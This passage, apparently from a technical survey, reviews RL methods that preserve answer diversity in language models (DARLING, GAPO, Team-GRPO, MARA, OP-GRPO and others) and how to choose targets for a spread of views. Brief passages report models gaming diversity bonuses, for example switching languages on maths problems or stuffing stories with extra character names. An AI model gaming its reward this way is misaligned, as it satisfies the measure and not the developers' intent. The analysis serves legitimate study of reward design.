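Ordinary GRPO removed 61 percent of the smaller model's distinct answers, one of the largest losses in any experiment with a judged reward. DARLING avoided that loss and improved quality more than GRPO did. The researchers think more varied responses help the model explore during training.

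The counts of distinct answers probably overstate DARLING's diversity somewhat. Its classifier was trained on the same 1,000 human-labelled pairs as the one NoveltyBench uses to count distinct answers. On 100 other pairs, it agreed with people 78 percent of the time. A model rewarded for this classifier's mistakes could also score well on NoveltyBench if the benchmark's classifier makes the same ones. This can't explain the gains in quality, which were measured by other judges.

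DARLING also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and this matters far more with the bonus than without it. Restoring the division cut the smaller model's distinct answers from 5.49 to 3.35. In ordinary GRPO, the division changed the number of distinct answers by only 0.2.

In one example, a user asks for the name of one online shop for leather wallets, without the reasoning. The larger Llama model originally answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, but it also explained each choice at length despite the user's request.

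### Other ways to reward difference

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, reward rarity directly. Their method, GAPO, applies to prompts with a known list of valid answers. If the list has *L* entries and a valid answer makes up a share *f* of the group's valid responses, its reward is

$$r = 1 - \left(f - \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

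An invalid answer gets −1. Suppose the model has to pick one of eight planets, and five of its eight responses are Earth. Each of those five gets 0.5, while a response whose planet appears only once gets 1.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models to pick randomly from lists of 4 to 12 items, and the models then also gave more varied answers to open requests such as naming a city. Over 500 attempts per category, the number of different answers from the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 24 to 147. On eight short creative tasks, the mean embedding distance between its responses rose from 0.20 to 0.41. Jokes remained repetitive, though. All ten samples from the original model were the one about why scientists don't trust atoms, and five out of ten still were after training. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 83.5 to 77.2 percent under exact scoring but rose under more flexible scoring.

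GAPO treats all valid answers as equally good, which Anschel and colleagues list as a limitation. Equal treatment suits tasks such as naming a planet or a city, but on a contested question it would risk false balance, because a fringe position would receive a higher reward than a popular one.

Two other methods were designed for mathematics, where variety helps a model find solutions. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides each reward by 1 plus the response's total similarity to the rest of its group. In a group of six, a correct solution would keep 18 percent of its reward if its similarity to each of the others were 0.9, and 29 percent if it were 0.5. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 54.8 percent with GRPO to 56.7 percent with DRA-GRPO. The formula would need care on subjective tasks, because some reward models give negative scores. Dividing a negative score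 by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so among bad responses the most repetitive would be penalized least.

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the diversity of the whole group, then measures it again with one response left out. The difference is that response's contribution. A near-duplicate contributes little, or even a negative amount if the group would be more varied without it. SetPO adds this contribution to the advantage after GRPO has subtracted the group average. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8 percent accuracy on six mathematics tests with SetPO, compared with 47.2 percent with GRPO.

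PPR-GDE, the role-play method of Cao and colleagues, is the only one of these four methods whose developers trained with it on a judged, open-ended task. It combines the pairwise verdicts described earlier with a bonus based on how far a response's embedding is from the average embedding of a small subgroup of responses. The farthest response gets the full bonus and the nearest gets none.

| Model | Clusters before RL | After GRPO | After PPR-GDE |
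|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

PPR-GDE recovered between 22 and 37 percent of the clusters that GRPO removed. The gain may be modest partly because the formula switches the bonus off when the responses in a subgroup are all at nearly the same distance from the average. This threshold prevents training on meaningless differences, but it also means that the bonus does nothing to increase variety once a model's responses have become nearly identical.

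### Rewarding genre, style and tone

Unlike a single distance, the reward in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* specifies what should vary: a story's genre, tone, narrative style (descriptive, action-focused or heavy on dialogue) and character names. The model writes ten stories per prompt, and an LLM judge labels each one. A story scores higher when the number of stories sharing its label is closer to an even split. With three possible tones, an even split of ten stories would be 4, 3 and 3. If eight stories are neutral, one is humorous and one is somber, each neutral story scores 1/3 for tone and each of the other two scores 2/3.

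The bonus applies only to stories that pass at least two of three quality checks: following the prompt, being complete and avoiding commentary about the story itself. Other stories get only their quality score, so variety doesn't raise the reward for broken stories.

Before this reinforcement learning stage, the researchers continued pretraining the model on 18 million tokens of fiction. The table shows how many categories a set of ten stories from Llama 3.1 covered on average:

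| | Original model | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Genres (out of 9) | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Tones (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Styles (out of 3) | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The mean embedding distance between stories rose from 0.125 to 0.226, compared with 0.297 for stories people wrote for the same prompts. Human raters also rated the diversity of sets of five stories on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave this method 3.87 and two other methods that train for diversity 2.95 and 2.82. They didn't rate the original model.

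More than half of the gain in the average diversity score came from the extra pretraining. The extra pretraining also left most stories unfinished, but the reinforcement learning stage fixed this. The bonus achieved much less without the extra pretraining.

### How subtracting the average changes the credit

If a reward depends on one response alone, subtracting the group's average does no harm. The other responses' scores are unrelated to that response, so their effect averages out over many groups. A diversity bonus, however, depends on the other responses too. An unusual response makes the others in its group more distinctive, which raises their rewards and the group's average. GRPO then subtracts that higher average from the unusual response's own reward.

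*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, published in November 2026, works out the size of this effect. GRPO's advantage, without the division by the standard deviation, compares a response's reward with the average of the other K − 1 rewards:

$$r_k - \bar{r} = \frac{K-1}{K}\Big(r_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r_j\Big)$$

Averaged over all the groups it might appear in, a response *y* therefore gets credit in proportion to

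$$\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y), \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

Here own(*y*) is the expected reward of *y*, and ext(*y*) is the total expected reward of the other responses when *y* is in their group. If the aim is to raise the whole group's reward, α should be +1, because a gain for another response counts as much as a gain for *y*. If the developer subtracts a baseline that doesn't depend on the group, α is 0 and *y*'s effect on the other responses doesn't count. Under GRPO, α is negative, so a response loses credit for raising the others' rewards and gains credit for lowering them. This is the tournament in the paper's title. The result is exact for any reward that treats the other responses in a group alike.

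For a bonus based on the distance between pairs of responses, the loss is easy to calculate. The distance between two responses adds equally to both of their bonuses, so own(*y*) and ext(*y*) contain the same amount of bonus. Full credit would count it twice, while GRPO counts it 1 − 1/(K − 1) times. The share of the bonus that remains is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\right) = \frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

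| Group size | Share of the bonus that remains |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 3/7 |
| 32 | 15/31 |

The share approaches one half as groups grow but never reaches it. Quality keeps its full weight, because the quality of one response has no effect on the scores of the others. Subtracting the group average therefore shifts the balance from diversity toward quality. The loss is greater when a judge gives the whole group a single diversity score, because every response then gets the same bonus and subtracting the average removes all of it.

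### Groups of two

Suppose a group has two responses, each with quality $q = 0.8$, and the reward is $q(1 + 2d)$, where *d* is 1 if the responses differ and 0 if they are the same. Each response earns 2.4 if they differ and 0.8 if they are the same. In both cases, each reward equals the group average, so all the advantages are zero and training does not favor different answers over identical ones.

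If two answers have qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, their advantages are ±0.05 when the answers match and ±0.15 when they differ. The bonus therefore triples the push toward the better answer when the answers differ, and a larger bonus would make the model converge on its best answer faster. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it turns both pairs of advantages into +1 and −1.

The paper's correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the group as a whole. If *R* is the total reward of a set of responses, calculated as if that set were the entire group, the advantage is

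$$A_k = R(\text{group}) - \frac{K}{K-1}\,R(\text{group without } y_k)$$

This equals K times the change in average reward when response *k* joins the others. The four jokes have a total reward of 2.6 under DARLING's formula. Without one of the bug jokes, the other becomes unique and the total is 2.3. Without the fourth joke, the total is 1.7.

| Joke | Quality | GRPO with the bonus | Team-GRPO with the bonus |
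|---|---|---|---|
| Bug joke (each copy) | 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.47 |
| Third joke | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| Fourth joke | 0.6 | −0.05 | +0.33 |

The two methods use different scales, but they also give the fourth joke opposite signs. GRPO discourages it as much as it discourages a duplicate, while Team-GRPO reinforces it because the group's average reward would be lower without it.

For bonuses based on pairs, the correction needs no extra calls to a reward model or judge, because it reuses distances the bonus already requires. In groups of two, leaving out one response leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the method estimates the missing value from other prompts. SetPO's bonus also avoids the problem. It is already this kind of credit, since it measures a response's contribution to group diversity, and SetPO adds it after subtracting the group average.

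The identity shows that a group-based reward can bias the training signal even when its formula doesn't contain the model's parameters, because one response can still change another's reward. Anschel and colleagues had argued that leaving the parameters out of the formula was enough to keep the signal unbiased. The theory can explain why GAPO increased variety anyway. When all valid answers have the same quality, nothing opposes the bonus, so even half of it eventually spreads the answers evenly. The weakening matters when the judge scores some answers higher than others, as it usually does on subjective tasks.

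### What happened in training

The paper tested its predictions on Qwen3.5-9B, without a KL penalty. In the simplest test, the model chose among four options with fixed qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It also earned a bonus equal to the share of the other responses that chose a different option. These are the trained model's choices:

| Training | Best option | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
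| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 53.8% | 28.7% | 13.5% | 4.0% |

All the results were close to the theory's predictions. Team-GRPO gives some probability even to the worst option, because this reward increases with variety regardless of quality. Whether that is desirable depends on how the developer sets the bonus.

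The test closest to a contested question used GlobalOpinionQA. The model was prompted to answer a survey question as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. To encourage its answers to match that country's actual split, the training raised the reward for popular answers and lowered it for answers that others in the group had also given. After 200 steps, the researchers measured the squared error between the model's split and the real one on 510 unseen questions. The error before training was 0.20.

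| Group size | GRPO | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model much less representative than it was before training. On 97 percent of the test items, at least 90 percent of its answers were the same. Subtracting the group average had cancelled the penalty for repeating an answer, leaving only the reward for popular ones. A baseline that didn't depend on the group gave an error of 0.13, so subtracting the group average made the result worse.

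Larger groups prevented the collapse but didn't solve the problem. If a public were split 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent among four opinions, then according to the theory, GRPO with groups of eight would settle at 67.5 and 32.5 percent for the two most common opinions and drop the other two. A developer could therefore reward a model for matching public opinion and still end up with one that leaves out the views of a quarter of the public.

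For open-ended writing, the researchers trained on 4,000 chat prompts with a reward like DARLING's, $q(1 + 2d)$, where *d* is a response's average embedding distance from the rest of the group. They repeated each run three times and tested the models on NoveltyBench. Utility again combines novelty and quality over ten responses.

| Training | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of the first response |
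|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When prompted for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO in groups of two gave 23 in seven of ten responses. The Team-GRPO model gave six different primes.

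Team-GRPO produced more varied responses than GRPO, but a single response from it scored slightly lower, by 0.53 points out of ten with groups of two and 0.37 with groups of eight. Both methods improved on the original model by much more than that. But most users read only one response, and a company that evaluates its models one response at a time would choose GRPO. Team-GRPO also gave only slightly more distinct answers than the original model, so it mostly prevented a loss of diversity.

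With groups of two, Team-GRPO produced 1.12 more distinct answers than GRPO when the researchers compared checkpoints at the same distance from the starting model. GRPO had moved the model further during training, but that does not fully explain its lower variety. Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging a subset of 100 prompts, also found more distinct answers from Team-GRPO at both group sizes. Increasing the bonus under GRPO reduced variety, as the two-response calculation predicts. Raising the bonus coefficient from 1 to 2 lowered the number of distinct answers from 3.19 to 2.65.

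### Larger bonuses, and why DARLING still worked

If GRPO keeps only 3/7 of a bonus, one remedy is to multiply the bonus by 7/3. This works exactly when the bonus is added to quality and depends equally on both responses in each pair. In groups of four the multiplier is 3, and with it GRPO produced almost the same mix of answers as Team-GRPO in the four-option test. In groups of two GRPO keeps none of the bonus, so no multiplier works.

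When the bonus multiplies quality, a better response gets more from the same distance than a worse one. The two no longer share the bonus equally, and in general no coefficient corrects GRPO completely. It can come close, however. The paper calculated exact results for small sets of answers with graded qualities and distances, and expressed GRPO's group reward as a percentage of Team-GRPO's:

| Group size | Original coefficient | Best coefficient |
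|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 11% |
| 4 | 61% | 89% |
| 8 | 70% | 96% |

A developer using groups of eight can therefore recover most of the loss by tuning the bonus coefficient. But a published coefficient that works well at one group size may not work at another.

This helps to explain why DARLING increased diversity even though it also subtracts the group average. It raised the smaller Llama model from 5.28 distinct answers to 5.49, whereas GRPO with a similar bonus and the same group size reduced the count from 4.33 to 3.51 in the NoveltyBench runs. In theory, groups of eight weaken a bonus, but what remains could still be enough to increase diversity. DARLING's bonus is also stronger to begin with. A response identical to all the others gets no reward under DARLING, but under $q(1 + 2d)$ it still gets a third of the reward it would get if it were completely different.

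The exact calculations are consistent with this. With yes-or-no distances like those from DARLING's classifier, GRPO reached 93 percent of Team-GRPO's reward in groups of eight and 0 percent in groups of two. Another set of calculations for this type of reward gave 96 and 83 percent, so the loss in small groups depends heavily on the case. The two training experiments also used different models, distance measures and reward models, any of which could account for part of the gap. Training the same model twice on DARLING's exact reward, once with each kind of credit, would show how much variety DARLING still loses because of the subtraction.

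### Variety that isn't a difference of view

Assigning credit correctly makes a model better at earning its bonus, whatever the bonus measures. When DARLING replaced its classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response, the smaller Llama model produced 3.59 distinct answers instead of 5.49, although its responses were judged about as good. On mathematics problems, the model learned to earn this bonus by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

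Embedding distance is harder to increase by changing only the wording, but rewarding it can still fail to produce the intended kind of variety. In the short-story study, a version that rewarded only embedding distance scored 0.230 on that measure, slightly above the full method's 0.226. However, it scored 0.36 instead of 0.67 for variety of tone, and its score for variety of style was lower than before training. The bonus for names could also be earned in an unintended way. Under its first formula, the model put 62 different names into each set of ten stories, up from 28, because a few repeated names count for less among many new ones. Capping the number of names that counted brought the total down to 26 and also reduced repetition.

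A bonus can also overwhelm the rest of the reward. When Cao and colleagues kept their diversity bonus but replaced the pairwise verdicts with ordinary scores, the 3-billion-parameter model produced 7.7 clusters, more than twice as many as before training. Its score for matching the character's style was 4.2 out of 5, compared with 5.0 for the full method. Much of that variety probably came from answers the character wouldn't give.

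None of these bonuses measures which side of a contested question a response takes. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to answers that support a car ban with exemptions and 0.2 to answers that oppose any ban, and a group contains seven supporting answers and one opposing answer. If the seven give different reasons, DARLING's classifier may treat all eight responses as distinct. The rewards are then 0.9 and 0.2, and training makes the opposing view less likely. If a classifier compared only stances, each supporting answer would differ only from the opposing one, so with the same quality scores its reward would be 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13. The opposing answer would still receive 0.2, and training would reinforce it.

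The short-story reward could be adapted into such a bonus by replacing genres with stances. SPOD, which labels families of software proposals, works similarly. Both depend on a fixed set of categories and a model that assigns them correctly. Correct assignment is harder for opinions than for genres because language models tend to count a reworded opinion as a new one.

Even a bonus for stances would reward differences between responses, not coverage within each one. If all eight responses present the same four positions on the car ban, they count as duplicates and earn no bonus. A response that argues for only one position differs from the others and earns the full bonus. The bonus could therefore train a model that presents the whole debate to each user to present only one side, which would vary from user to user.

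## Training toward a chosen spread of views

The mix of answers a diversity bonus produces depends on the size of the bonus, the gaps in quality between answers and the group size. A developer can instead choose the target distribution and then work out which rewards would produce it.

Suppose a model's answers to the car-ban question fall into four kinds, which a judge scores as shown in the table. The last three columns show the mix that perfect training would produce if each kind were a single response. One column is for ordinary RLHF with β at 0.1, and the other two are for methods that change the reward.

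| Answer | Reference model | Score | RLHF | MARA | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with exemptions | 60% | 0.9 | 90% | 33% | 36% |
| Total ban | 10% | 0.8 | 6% | 33% | 32% |
| No ban | 20% | 0.7 | 4% | 33% | 28% |
| Poor answer | 10% | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

### Raising the reward of rare answers

MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), a method from GX-Chen and colleagues, aims to make all good answers equally likely. The developer sets a threshold for acceptable quality. Among the responses that reach it, the algorithm picks an anchor, *z*, which is the one the reference model was most likely to give. Every acceptable response *y* then gets the reward

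$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and all other responses keep their original scores. In RLHF's target distribution, the term for rarity then cancels the reference probability, which leaves the same value for every acceptable response.

In the example, a threshold of 0.6 makes the answer with exemptions the anchor, and its reward stays at 0.9. The reference model generates the total ban a sixth as often as the anchor, so the reward for that answer rises from 0.8 to 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 6, or 1.08. The reward for "no ban" rises from 0.7 to 1.01. These modest increases are enough to make the three views equally likely.

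MARA ignores differences in quality among answers that score above the threshold, but it does not protect answers below it. When a task has no natural threshold, GX-Chen and colleagues use an upper percentile of the scores in each batch. If a judge consistently gave low scores to answers against the ban, those answers would fall below the threshold and training would remove them as before.

The method also evens out the probabilities of individual responses rather than viewpoints. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long or oddly worded essay is far less likely than a short conventional one that makes the same argument. If both pass the threshold, MARA gives the less likely one a higher reward.

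In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either number. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. In many of the MARA runs, the model produced both about equally often.

MARA was also tested on a task without a verifier. A 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on chat prompts, using a reward model's scores, and tested on creative prompts. The training used MARA with RLOO, a group-sampled method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

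| Training | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity | Score from a second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The best version of MARA gave more distinct answers than GRPO and scored higher. But each count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so its lead in distinct answers could be due to chance. Every trained version had lower embedding diversity than the original model. MARA also had little lost diversity to restore in this test, because GRPO removed about 1 percent of the distinct answers, compared with 61 percent in the DARLING experiment.

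### Dividing reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues trace collapse to the larger updates that common answers receive, and their remedy cancels that advantage directly. *Inverse probability scaling* divides each answer's reward by the probability that the current policy gives it:

$$\tilde r(y) = \frac{r(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

In the simplified model, the policy is then stable when each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward. The four scores in the example add up to 2.5, so the answer with exemptions gets a probability of 0.9/2.5, or 36 percent.

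The GRPO version estimates each view's probability from the group. Suppose six of eight responses take one view and two take another, all with a reward of 1. The estimated probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4. The group average is 2, so training discourages the common view and reinforces the rare one. A lower limit on the estimated probability prevents extreme rewards for answers that appear only once.

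A target proportional to reward still includes poor answers. If the model could write 20 different poor answers with a score of 0.1 each, they would together make up 45 percent of the target. The target also depends on where the scoring scale puts zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave RLHF's target unchanged, but here it would raise the single poor answer's share from 4 to 24 percent. Judges' scores for style or fairness rarely have a meaningful zero, so a developer would have to choose one, and the choice would affect the mix of answers. Sinha and colleagues warn that more diversity can preserve undesirable answers that the reward doesn't penalize enough.

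They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many known valid solutions. GRPO found 16 percent of the valid solutions to puzzles about cause and effect, and the scaled version found 44 percent. The figures were 32 and 90 percent for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and 10 and 61 percent for logical rules. None of their tasks was subjective. In the grid world with two equally good destinations, the scaled version visited both about equally often but used only a few paths to each, so it preserved variety only in the destination, which was the outcome the researchers counted.

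Counting becomes a problem with prose, because no two essays are identical. Every essay in a group of eight would have an estimated probability of one eighth, and dividing all the rewards by the same number has no effect after normalization. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, therefore divide by how crowded the space around a response is:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\!\big(-\lVert e_i - e_j\rVert^2 / 2h^2\big)}$$

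Here $e_i$ is the embedding of response *i*, and *h* sets how close two embeddings must be to count as neighbors. The sum is about 1 for a response unlike all the others and K if all K responses are identical. DRA-GRPO uses nearly the same formula. In a navigation task with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO ended every trip in the same region, while the scaled version ended 24 to 26 percent of its trips in each. The method also produced more varied images when used to train a language model to rewrite prompts for an image generator. On contested questions, it would share a weakness of embeddings, which can place opposite opinions close together.

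### Setting the shares directly

With both of these methods, a developer can't ask for a particular mix. In the second half of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking and colleagues define a *pluralism target*, *q*, which sets how often each perspective should appear. They then maximize RLHF's objective on the condition that the model's actual shares stay within a chosen distance of *q*. An equivalent form replaces this condition with a second penalty:

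$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p_\pi$ is the share of each perspective among the model's responses, and λ controls how much a mismatch costs. They prove that the best policy changes only how often each perspective appears. Among responses with the same perspective, the relative probabilities are the same as under RLHF, so training can still favor the clearest argument against the ban. The shares are a compromise between RLHF's shares and the target:

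$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}$$

Suppose again that 50 percent of residents want a ban with exemptions, 20 percent want a total ban and 30 percent want no ban, and that the developer uses these shares as the target. With β at 0.1 and λ at 0.4, the new objective would produce shares of 61, 17 and 22 percent, excluding poor answers, compared with 90, 6 and 4 percent under RLHF. If β then shrank toward zero, the share for a ban with exemptions would approach 100 percent under RLHF, while the new objective would still give 19 percent to a total ban and 22 percent to no ban.

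Estimating these shares separately for every prompt would take many samples, so the practical version, *stance-distribution matching*, pools answers from different prompts. One LLM judge decides whether a prompt bears on the chosen value dimension, and another rates each answer's stance from 1 to 7. The system tracks the stances of roughly the last 256 answers and adds log *q*(*s*) − log *p̂*(*s*) to the reward of an answer with stance *s*, where *q*(*s*) is the target share and *p̂*(*s*) is the recent share. If the target for a stance is 25 percent and its recent share is 5 percent, the reward for each answer with that stance rises by about 1.6. If its recent share is 50 percent, the reward falls by about 0.7. Unlike the paper's other runs, training samples eight answers per prompt and normalizes their advantages within the group.

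Dierking and colleagues report two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using open-ended versions of their questions about cultural values. In each run, a reward model favored one side of one dimension, and the target applied to another, which was attitudes to hierarchy in the first run and individualism versus collectivism in the second.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Default answers on the rewarded side | 43% → 97% | 82% → 91% |
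| KL divergence from the target on the other dimension | 0.58 → 0.24 | 1.12 → 0.67 |

The model therefore learned what the reward favored and also moved closer to the target. The gain in the second run came mainly from a drop in neutral answers, from 24 to 14 percent, because the target gave them no weight. The evidence is preliminary because the measurements depend on the same kind of LLM judgment that guided training, and because a run with the same reward but no target would be needed to show how much narrowing the method prevented. Dierking and colleagues leave the method's effect on steerability for later work.

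A model could also meet a pooled target without ever varying its answer to a given question, for example by defending hierarchy on every question about work and opposing it on every question about family. Dierking and colleagues consider a pooled target more natural because the mix across prompts is what matters in use, even if the model takes the same stance each time a question is repeated. But everyone who asked about the car ban could then get an answer that takes the same side. The group comparison makes this hard to correct, because if all eight answers to a prompt take the same stance, they get nearly the same adjustment, and subtracting the average removes it.

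The survey experiment in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* set a target for each question. The model answered with a single letter, so no judge was needed to count its opinions.

### Putting more views into each answer

None of these methods helps a reader who sees only one answer and wants the full range of views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic train a model to cover that range within a single response. Their method, OP-GRPO, changes only the reward and keeps the rest of standard GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation.

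The reference perspectives come from ValuePrism, a dataset of social situations and the values, rights and duties relevant to them. A ChatGPT model generated the perspectives, and human annotators reviewed them. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and, where too few remained, had another model write more for people to check. This left 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned each model on 16,000 examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary.

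The main part of the reward is coverage, the fraction of the reference perspectives that appear in the model's list. The system matches listed perspectives to references using similarity scores from a fine-tuned embedding model. It accepts a pair only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity passes a threshold, then removes both from the pool and repeats until no pair qualifies. This prevents several listed perspectives from matching the same reference. The system also masks words from the question, because those words can make unrelated arguments look alike.

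A second part of the reward is for uniqueness, the number of distinct perspectives in the list divided by the list's length. Suppose there are five reference perspectives on the car ban, and an answer lists air quality, shopkeepers' income, access for disabled residents, and the same point about access in other words. If the first three match references, coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 3/4. Coverage contributes at most 1.5 to the reward, uniqueness at most 0.3, and correct formatting at most 0.2.

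Without the uniqueness reward, one model's answers kept getting longer during training, whereas with it their length stabilized. But giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the average match with the references on five-perspective questions from 54.6 to 43.7 percent.

The table compares models prompted to give several perspectives with trained models given no such instruction. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which a classifier assigned a probability above 0.33 that the answer expressed the reference perspectives. OP-Bench is the outside benchmark, scored using judge instructions that the researchers adjusted.

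| Model | Accuracy on the researchers' test | OP-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, explicit prompt | 31.5% | 0.326 |
| The same model after OP-GRPO | 78.9% | 0.359 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, explicit prompt | 25.6% | 0.337 |
| The same model after OP-GRPO | 78.1% | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, explicit prompt | 52.4% | 0.441 |

The smaller model's accuracy on the researchers' own test more than doubled, but its OP-Bench score rose by only a tenth, and GPT-5.4 did best on that benchmark. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning which perspectives ValuePrism contains and how they are worded. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may lean toward the values of majority groups, and a model trained to reproduce its lists would learn that bias too.

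The supervised fine-tuning may also account for part of the gain, since no model in the comparison was trained with that stage alone. But the quality of the reward clearly mattered. On five-perspective questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 88.0 percent with the full reward, compared with 44.5 percent with an untuned embedding model and the simple matching rule, which was close to the 46.7 percent from explicit prompting.

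Group-sampled training can therefore widen coverage within a response when the reward increases with coverage. The group comparison still concentrates probability on high-scoring answers, but here those answers contain many views. The reward doesn't encourage different responses to the same prompt, so the model could give everyone the same list. The coverage formula also doesn't penalize a perspective that matches no reference, so the model can include an invented view without lowering its score, as long as that view differs from the others.

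### Choosing the target

Someone has to decide which views belong in the list or how often each should appear. In Dierking and colleagues' method, the developer specifies this target, but they leave open how to choose it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* argues that the choice must also state whose views define success. For the car ban, these could be the views of the city's residents, commuters from the suburbs or the whole country, and the share holding each view would differ between these populations.

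A model can also match a population's overall shares while being wrong about the groups within it. In the survey's example, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another group of equal size prefer option A. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still match the overall figure of 50 percent.

A developer who matches the spread of answers to the share of people holding each view does not have to rank opinions by merit, but popularity is a poor guide on questions of fact. If a fifth of the public believed a false medical claim, the model would repeat it in a fifth of its answers. It would also give a defensible view held by 2 percent of people in only one answer in fifty.

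Equal weights would protect that small minority, but each view's share would depend on how the developer divides up the debate. With three views on the car ban, "no ban" gets a third of the answers. If the developer split "ban with exemptions" into separate views for taxis, residents and deliveries, there would be five views and "no ban" would get a fifth, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Equal weights also risk false balance if the list includes fringe claims.

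Excluding false views takes more than giving them a weight of zero, because many positions combine values with factual claims. "Shopkeepers' livelihoods should come first" is a value judgment, while "the ban would bankrupt most shops" is a prediction that evidence could refute. Removing every answer against the ban because some make this prediction would also remove the value judgment. The objective behind stance-distribution matching can treat the two separately. The target can preserve the stance, while a reward that penalizes false claims favors accurate arguments for it. This works only if the judge can tell an unpopular value from a factual error.

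Coverage needs a list of defensible positions as its target, while spread needs a set of frequencies. An answer that covers the list can include an uncommon position without giving it equal space or implying that it is widely held. Such an answer helps a person trying to understand the car ban more than one position drawn at random would. Frequencies make more sense for a short story or a line of role-play, where each response can take only one form.

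Using the wrong kind of target would penalize good answers. The targets in the stance-distribution experiment gave no weight to the midpoint of the scale, so an answer the judge placed there lost reward even if it was careful and balanced. OP-GRPO's reward would give a low score to a persuasive essay for one side, even if the user had asked for one. To train for both properties, a developer would first have to identify which prompts call for a survey of views and which call for a single view.

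## What narrower answers do to the views users meet

A person who asks a chatbot about the car ban usually reads only one answer, so a response that covers few views directly limits the views that person sees. A loss of diversity across samples is harder to notice because it shows only when the answers given to many readers are compared.

Suppose a model argues for one of four positions, each a quarter of the time. Two readers will get different positions 75 percent of the time. If training raises one position to 97 percent and leaves 1 percent for each of the others, that chance falls to about 6 percent. Each reader still gets one well-argued case, but out of 1,000 readers, only about 10 will see each of the rarer positions, down from about 250.

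Developers' published rules for their models mostly concern how answers cover different views. Under OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly and, by default, not take a side. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. These rules describe intended behavior, which the models may not always follow. As with OP-GRPO, balancing views within each answer would not make answers vary between users.

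### Asking another company's model

Steerability helps only users who know which view to ask for. Others can try a different provider, but its model may give the same answer. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured how often different models do this. The October 2026 version covers 105 models from more than twenty laboratories. Each model received 96 short requests, such as to name a tree in one word, and usually received each request eight times. Parikh counted exact matches between words, which avoids the problem with embedding similarity in the *Artificial Hivemind* dispute.

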